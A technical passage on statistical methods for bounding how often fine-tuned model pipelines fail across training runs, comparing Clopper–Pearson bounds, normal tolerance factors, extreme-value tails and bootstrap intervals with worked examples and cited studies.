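Choi and colleagues measured the practical difference between using such a bound and using an ordinary summary. They call pipelines "recipes" and propose that developers publish a *recipe card* with each fine-tuned model. The card states the bar, the number of runs, the number that failed and the Clopper–Pearson upper bound. They also surveyed the published descriptions of 300 fine-tuned language models. Three gave results from more than one training run, and none gave a failure rate.

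Choi and colleagues fine-tuned nine language models, from BERT-base (110 million parameters) to Qwen3-14B (14.8 billion), with training sets of 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples. They ran each of the 36 resulting pipelines 59 times, for 2,124 runs in total. The task was to decide whether an answer to a question was hallucinated (made up). Each run's seed determined which examples were drawn from a larger pool, their order, the initial weights and the dropout. The score was *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies on true and on hallucinated answers, so guessing gives 50%. They tested every run on the same 500 examples.

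One pipeline trains the model RoBERTa-large on 2,000 examples. Most of its 59 runs scored about 97%, but 12 scored below 70%, several of them near 50%. The mean was 88.4%, though almost no run scored close to that. A random sample of five of these runs would have a 31% chance of including none of the 12 that scored below 70%.

Choi and colleagues set the passing score at 70% and the highest acceptable failure rate at 10%. They then turned six ways of interpreting the scores into rules for approving a pipeline.

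- The *mean* rule and the *median* rule approve if the mean or median score reaches the bar.
- The *bootstrap* rule resamples the runs many times, calculates the mean each time and approves if the 10th percentile of these means reaches the bar.
- The *mean minus two standard deviations* must reach the bar under another rule, which would leave few runs below the bar if the scores were normally distributed.
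- The *failure fraction* rule approves if at most 10% of the observed runs failed.
- The *recipe card* rule approves if the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, at 90% confidence, is at most 10%.

They applied each rule to the first five runs of every pipeline and then to all 59. In a separate test, they randomly split each pipeline's runs 1,000 times, using 29 for the decision and holding out 30. The last column of the table gives the share of approvals in which more than 10% of the held-out runs failed.

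| Rule | Approved from 5 runs | Approved from 59 runs | Approved from 59 runs although more than 10% failed | Approvals with too many held-out failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 27 of 36 | 27 | 15 | 48.0% |
| Median | 27 | 27 | 15 | 48.3% |
| Bootstrap | 25 | 27 | 15 | 45.7% |
| Mean minus two standard deviations | 16 | 11 | 0 | 4.3% |
| Failure fraction | 19 | 12 | 0 | 8.9% |
| Recipe card | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0.6% |

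The mean, the median and the bootstrap interval for the mean describe the middle of the run distribution. More runs made them more precise but hardly changed the decisions, and more than half of the pipelines accepted on the basis of these summaries failed in over 10% of runs. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries were not designed to measure a failure rate. The experiment shows that a pipeline with a good mean can still fail often when it is rerun.

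The two rules that use the low scores more directly went wrong at five runs, because five runs often contain no collapsed run. In that case *s* comes out small, so the mean minus two standard deviations looks high, and the failure fraction rule takes the failure rate to be zero. Both rules approved fewer pipelines when they had all 59 runs. The recipe card rule could not approve any pipeline from five runs, because even with no failures the bound is 37% at 90% confidence. Bringing the bound under 10% takes 22 clean runs, or 59 runs with at most two failures.

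Because the recipe card rule is cautious, it can reject sound pipelines. Of the 27 pipelines with a mean above the bar, 12 failed in at most 10% of their runs, and the rule approved nine of those. The other three trained DeBERTa-v3-base and had between three and five failures in 59 runs. Three failures are 5% of the runs, but the upper bound on the true rate is 11.0%, so 59 runs can't settle whether it is below 10%. A rejection therefore doesn't show that a pipeline's failure rate is high. Finding how many runs would give a sound pipeline a good chance of approval takes a separate calculation.

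The held-out percentages are imprecise because 30 runs give only a rough estimate of a failure rate. A pipeline that truly fails 8% of the time would fail in more than 10% of its 30 held-out runs in about 22% of splits. The rule guarantees at most a 10% chance of approving a pipeline whose true failure rate is above 10%, so the 0.6% is not its guaranteed error rate.

Choi and colleagues tested their models on ordinary data, from the same source as the training examples. The same arithmetic works for a shifted test, because it needs only independent runs, one score for each run and a bar. So 22 clean runs give the same bound on the failure rate whichever test produced the scores. A failure count from one test does not apply to another, though. McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models all scored above 83% on ordinary test sentences, but none scored above about 66% on the subject-object swaps.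 With a bar of 70% on both tests, no run fails the ordinary test, so the failure rate there is at most 3%, and every run fails the shifted test, so the failure rate there is at least 97%.

The result also depends on the score below which a run counts as bad. When Choi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on 500 examples, none of the 59 runs scored below 50%, but 24 scored below 55% and 46 below 70%. A 50% threshold is useless on this test because a model that has learned nothing scores 50% and passes.

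### How often, but not how badly

A bound on the failure rate, like a quantile, limits how often runs fall short but not by how much. Some of the 15 pipelines that the mean rule wrongly approved had occasional runs that collapsed, while others had many runs just under 70%. Both kinds of run count equally as failures.

The 59-run bound also allows rare failures by design. If 1% of runs fail, there is a 55% chance that a set of 59 runs will include no failures. Pál and Makai noted in 2013 that the confidence and the quantile can be traded against each other. For example, 59 runs bound the 5th percentile with 95% confidence, the 2nd with 70%, and the 1st with only 45%.

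A study of simulated hardware, rather than training runs, shows how far the worst case can lie beyond such a bound. In *Targeted Search Shows That Random-Device Testing Underestimates Worst-Case Error*, Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026) simulated neural networks that compute partly with light. Any real device of this kind would deviate slightly from its design, for example because a lens is a little out of focus. They described these deviations with 32 quantities, each allowed to vary within a fixed tolerance. For each of 120 trained networks, they tested 1,000 devices drawn at random from within the tolerances. They also searched for the device within tolerance that gave the network the largest error.

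In all 120 cases, the search found a device whose error was 1.06 to 2.71 times the largest among the 1,000 random devices. Since no random device reached the error found by the search, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the chance of drawing one that does is 0.37% for each network. For four of the networks, Roy and colleagues drew 100,000 random devices, and the largest error among them was 47% to 68% of the one the search found.

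Thirty of the networks predicted flow in a heat exchanger, where an engineer might set a limit on the error in the average pressure. Roy and colleagues also retrained nine heat-exchanger networks on a more detailed simulation of the hardware. With a limit of 1%, 11 of these 39 networks passed the 59-run test and stayed within the limit on all 1,000 random devices, but for each of them the search found a device that exceeded it. For five others, with a limit of 5%, the worst of 59 devices had an error between 4.5% and 4.9%. Between 0.1% and 0.8% of the random devices exceeded the limit, and the search found errors of 6.4% to 6.9%. The 59-run test was correct in these cases, because passing it supports only the claim that at least 95% of devices stay within the limit.

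For hardware, Roy and colleagues recommend both random testing, to estimate how often errors exceed a limit, and search, to learn how large errors can get. The search gives only a lower limit on the largest error, since a better search might find a worse device. Part of their reason for searching is that a manufactured device has one fixed set of deviations, which is unknown but not random. A training team does draw its seed at random, so the share of bad runs is the natural thing to measure. Searching for bad seeds would also be much harder. A search can adjust a device's settings gradually in the direction that increases the error, but neighbouring seed numbers produce unrelated models, so searching through seeds amounts to making more runs.

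## Bounds that assume a shape for the scores

The worst of five runs bounds only the 45th percentile, because this method uses only the order of the scores. Assuming a shape for the run distribution adds information. If the distribution is normal, its 5th percentile is μ − 1.645σ, so every run, including the good ones, helps to estimate it. Five runs are then enough to give a lower tolerance bound on the 5th percentile, but that bound may fail if the distribution is not normal.

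### The mean minus *k* standard deviations

The bound has the form

*x̄* − *k* × *s*

where *k*, the *tolerance factor*, is just large enough for the bound to lie at or below the true 5th percentile in 95% of samples. Its value follows from a short argument.

1. The bound holds if *x̄* − *ks* ≤ μ − 1.645σ.
2. Write *Z* for √*n*(*x̄* − μ)/σ. Rearranging step 1 gives (*Z* + 1.645√*n*) / (*s*/σ) ≤ *k*√*n*.
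3. For normal scores, *Z* is a standard normal draw, *s*/σ depends only on a chi-square draw with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom, and the two are independent. The ratio therefore has the same distribution for every normal pipeline, whatever μ and σ are. Statisticians call it the *noncentral t-distribution*, here with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom and a noncentrality of 1.645√*n*.
4. The smallest *k* that works is the 95th percentile of this distribution, divided by √*n*.

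The last column of the table gives the average bound for a pipeline whose scores are normally distributed with a mean of 72.2% and a σ of 6.26 points. The true 5th percentile of these scores is 61.9%.

| Runs | *k* for 95% of runs at 95% confidence | Average bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.66 | 29.7% |
| 5 | 4.20 | 47.5% |
| 10 | 2.91 | 54.5% |
| 20 | 2.40 | 57.4% |
| 50 | 2.07 | 59.3% |
| 100 | 1.93 | 60.2% |
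| Unlimited | 1.645 | 61.9% |

The printed table in the *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 1* gives matching values, 4.202 for five runs and 2.911 for ten. In the five-run example, the bound is 72.2 − 4.20 × 6.26, or 45.9%. If the pipeline's scores are normally distributed, we can be 95% confident that at least 95% of future runs will score above this bound. Covering 99% of runs raises *k* to 5.741 and lowers the bound to 36.3%.

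Most of the difference between 1.645 and 4.20 comes from not knowing σ. A team that knew σ and had to estimate only the mean would need 1.645 + 1.645/√5, or 2.38. The increase from 2.38 to 4.20 protects against samples in which the five scores happen to lie close together, since *s* is less than 0.42σ in one five-run sample out of 20.

When the scores are normal, a bound that assumes normality needs only about 22 runs to be as tight as the worst of 59 runs, which lies on average 2.31σ below the mean. Engineers use such bounds to verify designs and validate manufacturing processes. *Normal Tolerance Interval Procedures in the tolerance Package* lists documents on them from the US Environmental Protection Agency, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the standards body ISO.

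### Two standard deviations

A more common summary is the mean minus two standard deviations, which is 59.7% in the example, almost 14 points above the tolerance bound. The multiplier is two because 2.3% of a normal distribution lies more than 2σ below μ, but that holds only when μ and σ are known. When *x̄* and *s* from five runs replace them, an average of 7% of future runs score below this threshold, and the threshold is above the true 5th percentile in about 40% of such samples.

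For five runs, the handbook lists *k* = 1.961 for covering 90% of runs at 75% confidence. If the scores are normal, we can therefore say with roughly 75% confidence that at least 90% of runs will beat 59.7%. The factor for covering 95% of runs at 95% confidence doesn't fall to 2 until there are between 60 and 70 runs. This helps explain why the two-standard-deviation rule of Choi and colleagues approved more pipelines from five runs than from 59.

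### What hundreds of runs show about the shape

Coakley and Gundersen published the largest study of the question in *Scientific Reports* in May 2026. They trained image classifiers on four datasets and forecasting models on six collections of time series, such as road traffic and the temperature of electricity transformers. They ran 186 experiments, 28 on images and 158 on time series, with 100 seeds each, for a total of 18,600 runs. For 122 of the resulting distributions, they reported the range, the standard deviation and three measures of shape.

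- *Skewness* measures asymmetry. It is zero for a symmetric distribution and negative when the long tail is on the low side.
- *Outliers* are runs more than one and a half interquartile ranges outside the middle half of the scores. In a large normal sample, about 0.35% of runs are outliers on each side.
- The *Shapiro–Wilk test* compares the sorted scores with the positions expected for a normal sample. Its statistic *W* is close to 1 for a good match. Because the test rejects trivial deviations when there are 100 runs, Coakley and Gundersen also graded them by size, calling a deviation mild if *W* was between 0.95 and 0.98 and substantive if it was lower.

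| | Image classification | Time series forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Distributions tested | 28 | 94 |
| Non-normal at the 5% level | 12 | 59 |
| Substantively non-normal (*W* below 0.95) | 2 | 37 |
| Unusually bad runs per 100 | 1.0 | 2.83 |
| Unusually good runs per 100 | 0.86 | 0.36 |

The two outlier rows leave out the six image distributions that started from pretrained weights. Coakley and Gundersen conclude that systematic non-normality is specific to forecasting, because they compared the share of rejections with 50%. But a 5% test would reject only about one or two of 28 normal distributions, so 12 rejections are strong evidence that image classifiers' scores also deviate from normality, though usually by little. The most skewed image distribution came from a 56-layer ResNet and had a skewness of −0.94. By a standard approximation, this skew moves the 5th percentile from 1.65 to about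 1.9 standard deviations below the mean. The five-run bound usually lies much further down, so this much skew would do it limited harm.

The forecasting results include much worse cases. NLinear, a model with a single linear layer, had an average error of 0.428 across the 100 seeds when forecasting 336 steps ahead on one transformer dataset. The standard deviation was 0.0062, the range was 0.0608 and the skewness was 8.36. A sample's skewness cannot exceed the number of standard deviations between its mean and its most extreme value, so at least one run was about eight standard deviations worse than the average. That run alone must account for at least two thirds of the variance, but five runs drawn from these 100 would include it only 5% of the time.

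At the other horizons on the same dataset, NLinear's skewness was 1.68, 7.97 and 2.65. On another transformer dataset, 720 steps ahead, it was 0.29 and the test did not reject normality. A team therefore can't assume that its scores have the same shape as those of a similar pipeline. NLinear also had a larger number of unusually bad runs than the other three forecasting models, although its spread was often small. Coakley and Gundersen suggest that the bad runs occur because early stopping is its only protection against overfitting. An odd shape also doesn't mean that the bad runs matter much. In one case 14 of 100 NLinear runs were bad outliers, but the range of the errors was only 0.0023 on a mean of 0.451.

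All of these scores come from ordinary test data, and Coakley and Gundersen leave distribution shift to future work. For shifted data, the best-documented shape is the split of the 100 BERT models into two groups on subject-object swaps.

### Evidence for and against normality

In *Generalization performance distributions along learning curves*, Turan, Loog and Tax (2026) trained ten older kinds of classifier, such as logistic regression and decision trees, on ten small datasets. They trained each classifier 1,000 times at every training-set size, drawing a new training sample each time instead of changing a seed. The Shapiro–Wilk test rejected normality for about 94% of the score distributions, and a different normality test rejected it for 89%.

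With 1,000 repetitions, a test detects deviations from normality that hardly matter, so the percentages exaggerate the problem. At the largest training sizes, the typical accuracy distribution was nearly normal, with a skewness of −0.12 and an excess kurtosis of 0.19. For the same classifiers, the typical AUROC distribution had a skewness of −2.40 and an excess kurtosis of 8.23, far above the value of 3 used for a moderately heavy tail in the correction for *s*.

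Turan and colleagues also found distributions with two peaks. When they repeated a 20-fold cross-validation of a small neural network 1,000 times, one peak was above 50% accuracy and the other was below 50%, worse than guessing on a two-class task. Tuning a classifier's settings improved its average score but could leave a second peak near the untuned scores.

They then checked whether the shape of the score distribution changes decisions. They ranked the classifiers by the mean minus two standard deviations and again by the 2.5th percentile of the 1,000 scores. The two rankings would agree closely if the scores were normally distributed, but the top three differed 40% of the time for accuracy and 44% for AUROC. Both rankings used all 1,000 runs, so too few runs can't explain the disagreement.

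However, Turan and colleagues cite work by Bouthillier and colleagues, and *Beyond Point Estimates* by Lehmann and Paromau (2025), as finding that normality is a reasonable assumption for many, though not all, sources of variation in deep learning. Turan and colleagues' own distributions came closer to normal as the training sets grew, which they think partly explains why their results differ.

Jordan's 60,000 runs on CIFAR-10 also fit a normal distribution quite well at the extremes. They span 1.4 points, and the same number of draws from a normal distribution with the same standard deviation would span 1.3. Picard, in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, tried up to 10,000 seeds on the same dataset and concluded that the variance is not very large but that runs much better or worse than average are surprisingly easy to find. This is also consistent with a normal distribution, since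 the extremes of 10,000 normal draws lie on average nearly four standard deviations from the mean.

Scores on CIFAR-10 are close to normal for a reason that may not apply to robustness. About 95% of the variance in Jordan's runs was test noise. A sum of many nearly independent errors is close to normal whatever the models are like, so the normal shape comes mostly from the test. On shifted tests, real differences between runs can make up most of the variance, and those differences need not be normal.

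### When some runs collapse

The most damaging departure from normality is a mixture, in which most runs work and a minority collapse. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the large version of BERT 2,100 times on four language tasks, varying only the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. On the three tasks with fewer than 10,000 training examples, some runs diverged and scored close to what always giving the most common answer would score. On two of these tasks, detecting paraphrases and deciding whether one sentence implies another, the scores had two clear peaks. The standard deviation was 6.9 points on the sentence-implication task, which had 2,500 training examples, and 0.28 points on the fourth task, which had 67,000.

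A made-up example shows how this affects the normal bound. Suppose 90% of a pipeline's runs score 76% on average and the other 10% collapse to an average of 40%, with a standard deviation of 2 points in each group. Half of the collapsed runs, or 5% of all runs, score below 40%, so the true 5th percentile is 40%.

Five runs include no collapse with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. The table shows the result for typical samples.

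| Collapsed runs among the five | Probability | Mean | *s* | Normal bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 76.0% | 1.9 | 68% |
| 1 | 33% | 68.8% | 16.2 | 1% |
| 2 to 4 | 8% | 61.6% or lower | 16 to 20 | Below 0% |

A bound that claims 95% confidence therefore holds only 41% of the time. It is 28 points too high when it fails and too low to be useful when it holds. This happens because *s* is small when the sample contains no low-scoring runs. The mean minus two standard deviations, which is 72% in the most common case, has the same problem.

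Training more copies does not fix the normal bound. With 59 runs, about six will have collapsed, and the bound averages about 50%, still ten points above the true 5th percentile of 40%. It lies at or below 40% in only about one sample out of 50, so the actual confidence is lower than with five runs. As the number of runs grows, the bound approaches μ − 1.645σ, which is 54% for this mixture. The kurtosis correction doesn't help, because it concerns the precision of *s*, and here even the exact σ gives the wrong percentile. The lowest score among the same 59 runs is still a valid bound.

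### Why five scores can't test the assumption

It seems natural to test the scores for normality first and use the normal bound only if they pass. For five scores, the Shapiro–Wilk statistic is

*W* = (0.6646 × (highest − lowest) + 0.2413 × (second highest − second lowest))² / Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²

For the example, this gives *W* = (0.6646 × 16 + 0.2413 × 5)² / 156.8 = 0.89. The test rejects normality at the 5% level only if *W* is below 0.762, so the example passes.

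Passing a normality test with five runs is weak evidence that the scores are normal. In the invented mixture, the scores of the runs that don't collapse are normally distributed, so five such runs are statistically the same as five runs of a pipeline that never collapses. Any test that wrongly rejects 5% of normal samples will also reject 5% of these. Even if the test caught every sample that contained a collapse, it would flag this pipeline only 44% of the time. If only 2% of runs collapsed, 90% of five-run samples would contain no collapse.

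The difficulty extends beyond collapses. The normal bound concerns the lowest 5% of the distribution, and a sample of five runs contains on average 0.25 runs from that region. The distribution can look normal in the middle but not in the tail. Turan and colleagues make a similar complaint about the t-tests that researchers routinely use to compare models, since researchers can't properly check the assumption behind them with few scores.

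### Transforming the scores

Accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%, so no accuracy distribution is exactly normal. The usual remedy is to transform the scores to a scale without limits, compute the bound there and convert it back. The *logit* of a score *p*, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), is 0 at 50% and grows without limit as *p* approaches 100%.

The logits of the five example scores are 0.490, 0.895, 1.046, 1.153 and 1.266. Their mean is 0.970 and their standard deviation is 0.301. The bound is 0.970 − 4.20 × 0.301, or −0.296, which converts back to 42.6%. The untransformed bound was 45.9%, so the choice of scale changes the bound by about three points here. A team has to choose the scale before it sees the two results.

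The logit transformation prevents impossible bounds, such as the negative ones in the mixture table, and it should help most with scores close to 0% or 100%, where the limit compresses one side of the distribution. Scores of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite logits, so a common fix is to add half an example to the counts of both right and wrong answers before computing the logit. But no smooth change of scale can reveal a group of runs that is missing from the sample. In the invented mixture, the bound from five working runs is about 67% with the logit and 68% without it.

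### Fitting a mixture

If collapses are the problem, a team can model the scores as a mixture of two normal distributions. This model has five unknowns (the share of collapsed runs, and the mean and standard deviation of each group), and five scores are far too few to estimate them. Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, also breaks down in principle, because centring one group on a single score and shrinking that group's standard deviation towards zero makes the fit look arbitrarily good.

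Outside knowledge can reduce how much a team has to estimate. On the tasks where Dodge and colleagues found two-peaked scores, a collapsed run scores about as well as always giving the most common answer, which gets 53% accuracy on the sentence-implication task. A team that knows this score only has to estimate how often runs collapse and how the other runs' scores vary.

The limiting factor is still the share of runs that collapse. If that share could be more than 5%, the 5th percentile could be a collapsed score, however good the other runs are. Ruling that out with 95% confidence takes 59 runs without a collapse, as many as the worst-run bound requires without any model, so the mixture saves no runs for this purpose. It is more useful for describing a pipeline in which enough runs have collapsed to estimate how often that happens, because it separates the frequency of collapses from the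 ordinary spread.

Removing the collapsed runs may be better. Dodge and colleagues found that poor runs often stand out early in training, and they recommend stopping the least promising ones. If a team always uses the same rule to stop and restart such runs, the remaining scores may be close enough to normal for the bound to work. The rule can catch only collapses that show up on ordinary validation data, which the BERT failures on the subject-object swaps did not.

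### Extreme-value models

The last approach makes no assumption about the middle of the distribution and models only the tail. Fix a low threshold *u*, such as the 10th percentile, and for each run below it record the *shortfall* *y*, the distance from *u* down to the score. In the 1970s, August Balkema, Laurens de Haan and James Pickands proved that for a very wide class of distributions the shortfalls below an extreme enough threshold approximately follow one family, the *generalized Pareto distribution*:

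P(shortfall > *y*) = (1 + ξ*y*/β)^(−1/ξ)

The scale β sets the typical size of a shortfall. The shape ξ sets how quickly large ones become rare. With ξ = 0 the formula becomes the exponential e^(−*y*/β), with ξ above 0 the tail is heavier, and with ξ below 0 there is a worst possible score, β/|ξ| below the threshold. If a share ζ of runs scores below *u*, then for any *q* smaller than ζ, the *q*-quantile is

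*u* − (β/ξ) × ((ζ/*q*)^ξ − 1)

which becomes *u* − β ln(ζ/*q*) when ξ = 0. The attraction is that the formula extends beyond the data. With 100 runs, the worst-run argument can't bound the 1st percentile at 95% confidence, but a fitted tail gives an estimate and an interval for it.

The fit uses only the runs below the threshold, the tail runs. With a threshold at the 10th percentile, five runs include half a tail run on average, and 59% of the time they include none. Fifty runs include five on average and 100 include ten, and the method has to estimate both β and ξ from those tail runs. The standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of tail runs. For ten tail runs and a true ξ of 0, that is 0.32, so the 95% interval is about −0.6 to 0.6. This range includes tails that end soon after the threshold and tails much heavier than any score with a lower limit can have.

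The normal pipeline has a mean of 72.2% and a σ of 6.26 points. Its 10th percentile is 64.2%, its 1st percentile is 57.6%, and the average shortfall below the 10th percentile is 3.0 points. An exponential tail with β equal to that shortfall puts the 1st percentile at 57.4%, only 0.2 points too low. But if the team also has to estimate ξ, and has only ten tail runs, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.74β, or 2.2 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 53% to 62%. Even this interval is optimistic, because it treats the threshold as known and applies a large-sample formula to only ten runs.

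An interval nine points wide may still be useful from 100 runs. The more serious risk is that the sample misses a group of collapsed runs. The theorem applies sufficiently far into the tail, and a team can't tell whether its threshold is far enough. If each run has a 1% chance of collapsing, a set of 100 runs contains no collapse 37% of the time. The fitted curve then smoothly extends the tail of the working runs, with no sign that collapses can occur.

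It is unclear whether anyone has fitted such a model to scores across training runs. Coakley and Gundersen had 100 runs per distribution, enough for a rough attempt, but they counted outliers instead. They also rejected conditional value at risk because it can't be compared between tasks that use different performance measures. Turan and colleagues computed quantiles directly from their 1,000 repetitions, and Choi and colleagues counted failures.

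## What the bootstrap can and cannot do with few runs

The bounds on low quantiles above either need dozens of runs or assume a shape for the run distribution. The *bootstrap*, which the statistician Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, seems to need neither, since it assumes no shape and produces an interval from any number of runs. It draws new samples from the existing runs, which stand in for the run distribution. The method is popular in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error and runs vary a lot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says bootstrap intervals are often more robust than those from the usual formula. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends them as the default for most comparisons, but warns that they generally need more data to be tight.

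### The algorithm

1. Draw *n* scores at random from the *n* observed scores, with replacement, so that some scores can appear several times and others not at all. The result is a *resample*.
2. Compute the statistic of interest, such as the mean, from the resample.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 many times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This is the *percentile interval*.

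In the five-run example, one resample could be 62%, 74%, 74%, 78% and 78%, with a mean of 73.2%. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) recommends 10,000 resamples for routine use. With five runs there are only 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely ways to draw a resample, and 126 different resamples if the order doesn't matter, so a computer can go through all of them. Doing so gives an exact percentile interval for the mean of 66.8% to 76.4%.

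The textbook *t* interval for the same scores was 64.4% to 80.0%. The bootstrap interval is less than two thirds as wide, and it is too narrow for two reasons. First, resamples vary around the sample mean, so their spread corresponds to dividing the sum of squared deviations by *n* instead of *n* − 1. This makes the standard error of the mean too small by a factor of √(4/5), or 0.89. Second, the percentile interval does not allow for the uncertainty in *s*, so it in effect uses a multiplier of 1.96 where the *t* interval uses 2.776.

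More resamples don't help, because they only bring the estimate closer to the exact bootstrap result for these five scores. Hesterberg notes that people tend to use the bootstrap for small samples and classical formulas for large ones, and calls this backward. The percentile interval needs a moderate number of runs, and with about 20 it does nearly as well as it should for the mean of roughly normal scores.

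Even then, the interval only concerns the mean. This is why the bootstrap rule in the recipe-card study kept approving pipelines that failed often.

### Resampling runs or resampling test examples

A team can also bootstrap the test set by keeping one trained model, drawing test examples with replacement and recomputing the model's score each time. The interval shows how much this model's score might change on another test set from the same source. It doesn't measure how the score would change if the model were trained with another seed, however many test examples there are.

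For the ResNet-50 classifiers of D'Amour and colleagues, resampling the pixelated test images for one model would give an interval of about ±0.35 points, while the standard deviation across training runs was 2.4 points. If the scores are normally distributed, a second run's score would fall inside the first run's interval only about 8% of the time. A test set a hundred times as large would make the interval a tenth as wide and even less likely to contain the second run's score.

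To draw conclusions about runs beyond those it trained, a team has to resample whole runs, keeping each run's test results together. Reveron-Fonseca did this for the grid-world agents, treating the training seed as the unit of analysis and not counting the 64 maps as repetitions. The analysis of the differences between network designs also reported a *t* interval as a check on the bootstrap interval.

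### Low quantiles and the worst run

A bootstrap resample contains only observed scores, so no resample of the five example runs includes a score below 62%, the worst observed. The percentile interval for the pipeline's 5th percentile therefore can't extend below 62%. It can contain the true value only if at least one of the five runs fell below the true 5th percentile, which happens 23% of the time, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true value at most 23% of the time.

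The interval's exact limits depend on how the software estimates a percentile from few scores. A common definition takes the lowest score with at least 5% of the sample at or below it, which for five runs is the minimum. The percentile interval is then 62% to 74%. The table shows the true coverage of such intervals, which is how often they contain the true value. It also shows the coverage for the mean, calculated from Hesterberg's miss rates for normal scores. The figures for the 5th percentile come from the binomial distribution and hold for any continuous distribution of run scores.

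| Runs | Coverage for the mean | Coverage for the 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | 23% |
| 10 | 90% | 40% |
| 20 | 93% | 63% |
| 40 | 94% | 86% |
| 80 | 94% | 90% |

Bickel and Freedman (1981) proved in *Some Asymptotic Theory for the Bootstrap* that the bootstrap is valid for a fixed quantile as the sample grows. With 59 runs, the bootstrap percentile interval for the 5th percentile extends from the lowest score to the 7th lowest and has about 92% coverage. It is an order-statistic interval like the ones computed earlier from the binomial distribution, and it needs about as many runs.

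For the worst score itself, more runs don't help. Bickel and Freedman also gave counter-examples in which the bootstrap fails, including one about the endpoint of a distribution, the most extreme value it can produce. The reason is easy to calculate. A resample misses the worst observed run only if all *n* draws pick other runs, so it contains that run with probability

1 − (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ

The chance that a bootstrap resample includes the worst run is 67% for five runs and 63.4% for 100, and it approaches 1 − 1/*e*, or 63.2%, as *n* grows. The minimum therefore equals the observed minimum in about two thirds of resamples and is higher in the rest. But if a team trained a second set of runs of the same size, the new worst score would almost never equal the old one, and it would be lower half the time. *Counterexamples to the Bootstrap*, a set of lecture notes, gives a short proof that the bootstrap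 fails in a similar way for the best score when scores are spread evenly between zero and an unknown upper limit. As the sample grows, the rescaled gap between the best score and the limit approaches an exponential distribution, which is smooth. In the bootstrap version, the gap between the resample's best score and the observed best score is exactly zero about 63% of the time.

Loh (1984), in *Estimating an Endpoint of a Distribution with Resampling Methods*, replied that valid resampling intervals for an endpoint exist in some situations. That result is also asymptotic, so it does not guarantee that such intervals are valid with five runs.

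### The standard deviation

The bootstrap makes the spread look too small for the same reason. The variance of a resample averages (*n* − 1)/*n* times *s*², which is 80% of *s*² with five runs. In the example, that average is 31.4 squared points, while *s*² is 39.2.

The bootstrap also cannot produce a standard deviation above a fixed limit. The most spread-out resample contains only the lowest and highest scores, two copies of one and three of the other, and its standard deviation is 0.548 times the sample's range, or 8.8 points in the example. The percentile interval for σ is 1.4 to 8.2 points, compared with 3.8 to 18.0 for the chi-square interval. The lower end of the percentile interval is too low because many resamples repeat two or three similar scores and leave out the run at 62%.

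If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the range of five runs is less than 1.83σ about 30% of the time. In those samples, every bootstrap resample has a standard deviation below σ, so a percentile interval for σ misses it. The interval therefore covers σ at most about 70% of the time, and in practice less, because its upper end is below the largest possible resample standard deviation.

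The bootstrap's bias shrinks with more runs but may still be visible at 30. Reveron-Fonseca resampled the 30 seeds and got an interval of 0.0012 to 0.0053 for the variance between seeds. Applying the chi-square limits to the mean square for seeds, and treating the smaller sources of noise as known, gives a higher interval of about 0.0017 to 0.0066. The chi-square interval relies on normality, so it isn't necessarily better, but the bootstrap's bias would produce a difference in this direction.

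### Corrections for the mean

Statisticians have proposed many corrections to the bootstrap for small samples. The simplest is to draw *n* − 1 scores in each resample instead of *n*, which corrects the standard error of the mean. Hesterberg's *expanded percentile interval* uses ordinary resamples but reports a wider range of their means. With five runs, it cuts off only 0.1% of the resampled means at each end instead of 2.5%. This adjustment is calibrated for normally distributed scores, but Hesterberg found that coverage is still poor with five observations.

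The *studentized* interval, also called the bootstrap *t*, changes what is resampled. For each resample, it computes the ratio

(resample mean − sample mean) / (resample standard deviation / √*n*)

and uses the distribution of these ratios in place of Student's table. The table shows the results for the five scores, calculated from all possible resamples.

| Method | 95% interval for the pipeline's mean |
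|---|---|
| Student's *t* formula | 64.4% to 80.0% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 66.8% to 76.4% |
| Percentile, four draws per resample | 66.0% to 76.5% |
| Expanded percentile | 63.8% to 77.6% |
| Studentized bootstrap | 56.1% to 77.6% |

The studentized interval reaches much further down than the others. Resamples that leave out the run at 62% have a high mean and a very small standard deviation, which makes the ratio large. This allows for the possibility that the five real runs also contain too few bad ones. Hesterberg argues that any good interval for skewed data has to do this. In his simulations, the studentized interval did extremely well for normal data, even in very small samples. For data from the strongly skewed exponential distribution, it needed about 100 observations to bring the error rate on each side within a tenth of the nominal 2.5%. The percentile interval needed about 2,400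 and the *t* formula about 5,000.

This protection depends on the sample containing at least one bad run. In the invented pipeline where one run in ten collapses, most five-run samples contain no collapse, and the percentile interval from such a sample almost always lies entirely above the true mean of 72.4%. No form of resampling can add a collapse that is not in the sample, so the studentized interval is computed as if the pipeline never collapsed.

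### Corrections for the tail

None of the repairs for the mean lets a small sample describe the worst runs, but other variants come closer by assuming more.

The *bias-corrected and accelerated* interval, or BCa, adjusts the percentile method's cut-off points to account for resampled values lying mostly above or below the original estimate, and for the standard error changing with the quantity being estimated. Both adjustments need enough data to be estimated well. BCa is more accurate than the percentile method in theory, but its endpoints are still resampled values, so with the five example runs, its limit for the 5th percentile can't fall below 62%, and its limit for σ can't exceed 8.8 points.

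The *smoothed* bootstrap adds a little random noise to each draw, so a resample can contain new values. Hesterberg gives a noise level of *s*/√*n*, or 2.8 points in the example, to correct the bootstrap's narrowness for the mean. The lower end of the interval for the 5th percentile then moves from 62% to about 56.5%. This assumes that the run distribution continues smoothly for a few points below the worst run, with the exact distance set by the noise level. A separate group of collapsed runs would violate that assumption.

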